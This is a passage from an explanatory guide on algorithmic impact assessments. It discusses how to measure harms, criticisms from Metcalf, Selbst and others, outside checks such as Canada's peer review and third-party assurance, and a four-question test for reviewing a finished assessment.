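Rare harms would be difficult to study even then. Suppose the energy company's agent cuts off two households with medical equipment each year, and an assessment leads to changes that halve the number. Over five years, the company might count five mistakes instead of ten. Even if the changes had no effect, chance would produce a drop at least that large about 15% of the time. The company should still make the changes, because waiting for statistically significant results would leave families at risk.

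Common harms are much easier to track. When the employer retrains its screening tool and the share of qualified minority applicants it wrongly rejects falls from 12% to 8%, 80 fewer of the 2,000 who apply each year are wrongly rejected, far more than chance would explain. The employer would still have to show that the assessment caused the retraining, since an engineer might have noticed the problem anyway.

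An organisation with many systems could run a small experiment. If it has 40 low-risk tools waiting for a full assessment and can do only 20 this year, it could choose the 20 by lottery, then compare complaints and corrections between the assessed and unassessed tools. It shouldn't do this with high-risk systems, which need an assessment before anyone uses them.

### Four criticisms and the replies to them

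Many critics object that organisations assess themselves and keep the results private. The Stanford figures support this objection, since outsiders found something to add to most of the researchers' statements. The arguments for private self-assessment are that developers know the system best and that publicity can make them less frank.

Publishing an assessment doesn't fully solve the problem either. Canada's visa assessment is public, but most of the bias tests and audit records it refers to are not, so readers have to take its answers on trust. Giving an independent reviewer access to the evidence would probably achieve more than publishing the form alone.

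Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021) that the people who set up an assessment process decide what counts as an impact, and that what they choose can differ from the harm people actually experience. For example, a form records "processing time" as a number of days, but for the pregnant applicant it meant giving birth without her parents. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), which shares several authors with that paper, lists "impact" and "harms and redress" as separate parts to consider when designing an assessment process.

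The usual reply is that organisations can improve their forms and let other people help write them. Canada improved its form in 2023, when it began to require departments to evaluate effects on particular populations, taking gender and age into account, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. San José, in California, tried involving other people. Companies in a pilot there were training software to recognise potholes and illegal dumping in street images, as well as tents and vehicles that people lived in. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes how the organisation's researchers worked with the city's privacy office on a process that would let community groups respond to the pilot and influence its scope.

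A road engineer would probably want to know how many potholes the software missed, while someone living in a van would want to know who comes to the door after the software detects the van. Inviting both improves the form, but somebody still chooses whom to invite, so this only partly addresses Metcalf and colleagues' point.

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst points out that regulators have to rely on firms' knowledge and goodwill, because only the firms know their systems well enough to assess them. A firm tends to interpret an open question such as "Who could this harm?" in ways that suit its wish to make money and avoid being sued. Over time, answering the question can become a routine, with a standard answer. One of Johnson and Heidari's students noticed that the Canadian form left room for this, because it asked whether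 a procedure existed but didn't specify what it should contain.

Selbst still sees some use in assessments, although he expects them to struggle at first to make firms deal with harms early. They create records that regulators and researchers can learn from, even if many firms comply half-heartedly. He also thinks assessments could gradually help change what engineers regard as normal practice. The argument about records is persuasive only if someone outside the firm eventually reads them, so secrecy is again a problem.

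Nobody can foresee the effects of a general-purpose system from a description of it. In the classroom study, teams with the general-purpose chatbot had trouble with all three templates. One student wrote that the form seemed to be for someone "both creating a model and applying it to a given application domain". An expert whom Kim and colleagues interviewed had the same reservation about their newer method.

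Assessing each use separately helps the companies that build on a model. But before release, the model's developer can assess only the uses it thinks of, so it has to check its predictions later against how people actually use the model.

### Checks from outside

Canada's peer review is an outside check that takes fairly little work. Reviewers read the assessment and its supporting documents. They use the Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist* to check whether the documents support the answers and whether any discrepancies point to a different impact level. These checks would catch a team that had understated its system's importance.

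A peer review can cover less than the term suggests. The Government of Canada (2025) says in a guide that peer review should cover ethics as well as technical soundness. But when reviewers from Canada's National Research Council assessed the visa system, they concentrated on how the department had built the model rather than on how officers made decisions.

Kim and colleagues propose something more thorough, which they call third-party assurance. People from outside the organisation examine a system at several points in its development, both to find faults and to help the team fix them. They work in four steps:

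1. Identify the leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected people.
2. Interview them about each stage of the system's life, and collect the data, code and documents.
3. Grade each area of practice from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for how the team worked and once for the result.
4. Write a report with an overall grade and recommendations, then check at the next visit whether the team followed them.

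Separate grades for the work and the result are useful because a team can consult everyone and still build a poor system. The lowest overall grade, "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", is also useful because an organisation that refuses to hand over its test results gets that grade instead of a report on the documents it chose to share.

The researchers tried the method on two real systems. The first was a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already withdrawn. The researchers learned from interviews with four employees that managers had wanted to show they were doing something with AI, and that the team hadn't properly consulted the intended users at the start. One employee described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The second was a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing.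 A staff member there wanted to know how the model affected people later but had no way to find out.

Six experts also heard a ten-minute presentation of the method and mostly thought it would work. The researchers acknowledge that this is early evidence. They revised the method after the first trial, so only the second tested something like the finished version. During the two trials, they did not collect the data or performance results that the method calls for, or interview anyone who needed housing. The funders included a university centre sponsored by PwC, a firm that sells assurance services.

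The bigger obstacle may be finding organisations that want this. One of the experts, a lawyer at a car company, couldn't "fathom any organization" they had worked with submitting to it. A customer or regulator would probably have to require it. If there is money for only one visit, Kim and colleagues suggest making it while the organisation is still deciding whether the system is worth building.

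*Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) describes an audit for AI systems that are already in use. Researchers, public bodies and campaign groups can use it to check whether a project that claims to do good really does. Auditors interview the people behind the project about who governs it, how it is supposed to produce its benefits, what data and model it uses, and what social, environmental and economic effects it has. They then rate the answers against a set of criteria and publish an overview that people without technical knowledge can discuss.

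One principle of the method is that a project should explain publicly why AI serves the public interest better than the alternatives. Teams often skip that question in impact assessments because they have already chosen AI by the time they fill in the form. The method's weakness is that it relies on interviews, and a project's staff may not know about its harms or may prefer not to mention them. Auditors should also use outcome data when they can get it. Researchers found the bias in the hospital care algorithm by comparing its scores with patients' health records, and no interview with the developer would have replaced that comparison.

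### A short test for a finished assessment

A reviewer can learn a lot from four questions, given an hour with a finished assessment and a team member to consult. The answers here are for the employer's screening tool.

| Question | A good answer | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| What changed because of it? | "We retrained the model, and the gap between groups fell from five points to one." | "It raised awareness." |
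| Who disagreed? | "The reviewer wanted to delay the launch. Her reasons and our reply are on page nine." | "Everyone was aligned." |
| Which harm did you rate highest, and why? | "Wrongly rejecting qualified minority applicants, because of these test results." | "Damage to our reputation." |
| What did it miss? | "Applicants who use screen readers couldn't finish the form. We've added that to the next assessment." | "There haven't been any incidents." |

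To check whether an assessment changed anything, the reviewer should ask to see a design from before it began. If a safeguard credited to the assessment is already in that design, the assessment only described it. Sometimes "nothing changed" is an honest answer, particularly for a simple tool such as one that reads gas meters. If a company gives that answer for all 30 of its systems, its assessments are probably just paperwork.

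Disagreement, even if mild, is a good sign because people with different jobs rarely see a system's harms the same way. In the visa case, the outside reviewers recommended experimenting with more complex models, but the department kept its simpler ones because they were easier to explain. A reader can follow both arguments and decide who was right. If an assessment records no disagreement, the reviewer should ask who took part and whether any of them could have objected without risking their job.

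To check whether the team rated the right harm highest, the reviewer can describe the system to someone it affects and ask what would worry them most, before showing them the team's answer. If the answers differ, the team may still be right, but it should be able to explain why it ranked that person's worry lower.

The last question takes the most work, and the team can't answer it until people have used the system for a while. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that research should be reviewed afterwards as well as approved in advance, partly because advance approval has become a box-ticking exercise for some. The same goes for AI systems. The reviewer can collect a year of complaints, concern reports and staff corrections, and sort the harms they describe into three groups: those the assessment predicted and the team tried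 to prevent, those it predicted and the team accepted or ignored, and those it didn't predict.

Each type of incident calls for a different fix. If most of the incidents involve harms that the safeguards were meant to prevent, the safeguards aren't working and the team should test them again. If many involve risks that were identified and accepted, the assessors did their job, so the reviewer should talk to whoever accepted the risk. If the largest group involves harms the assessment missed, the team should include different people when it lists the harms, starting with some of those who complained. If there are no incidents to sort, the reviewer should try to file a complaint and track what happens to it.
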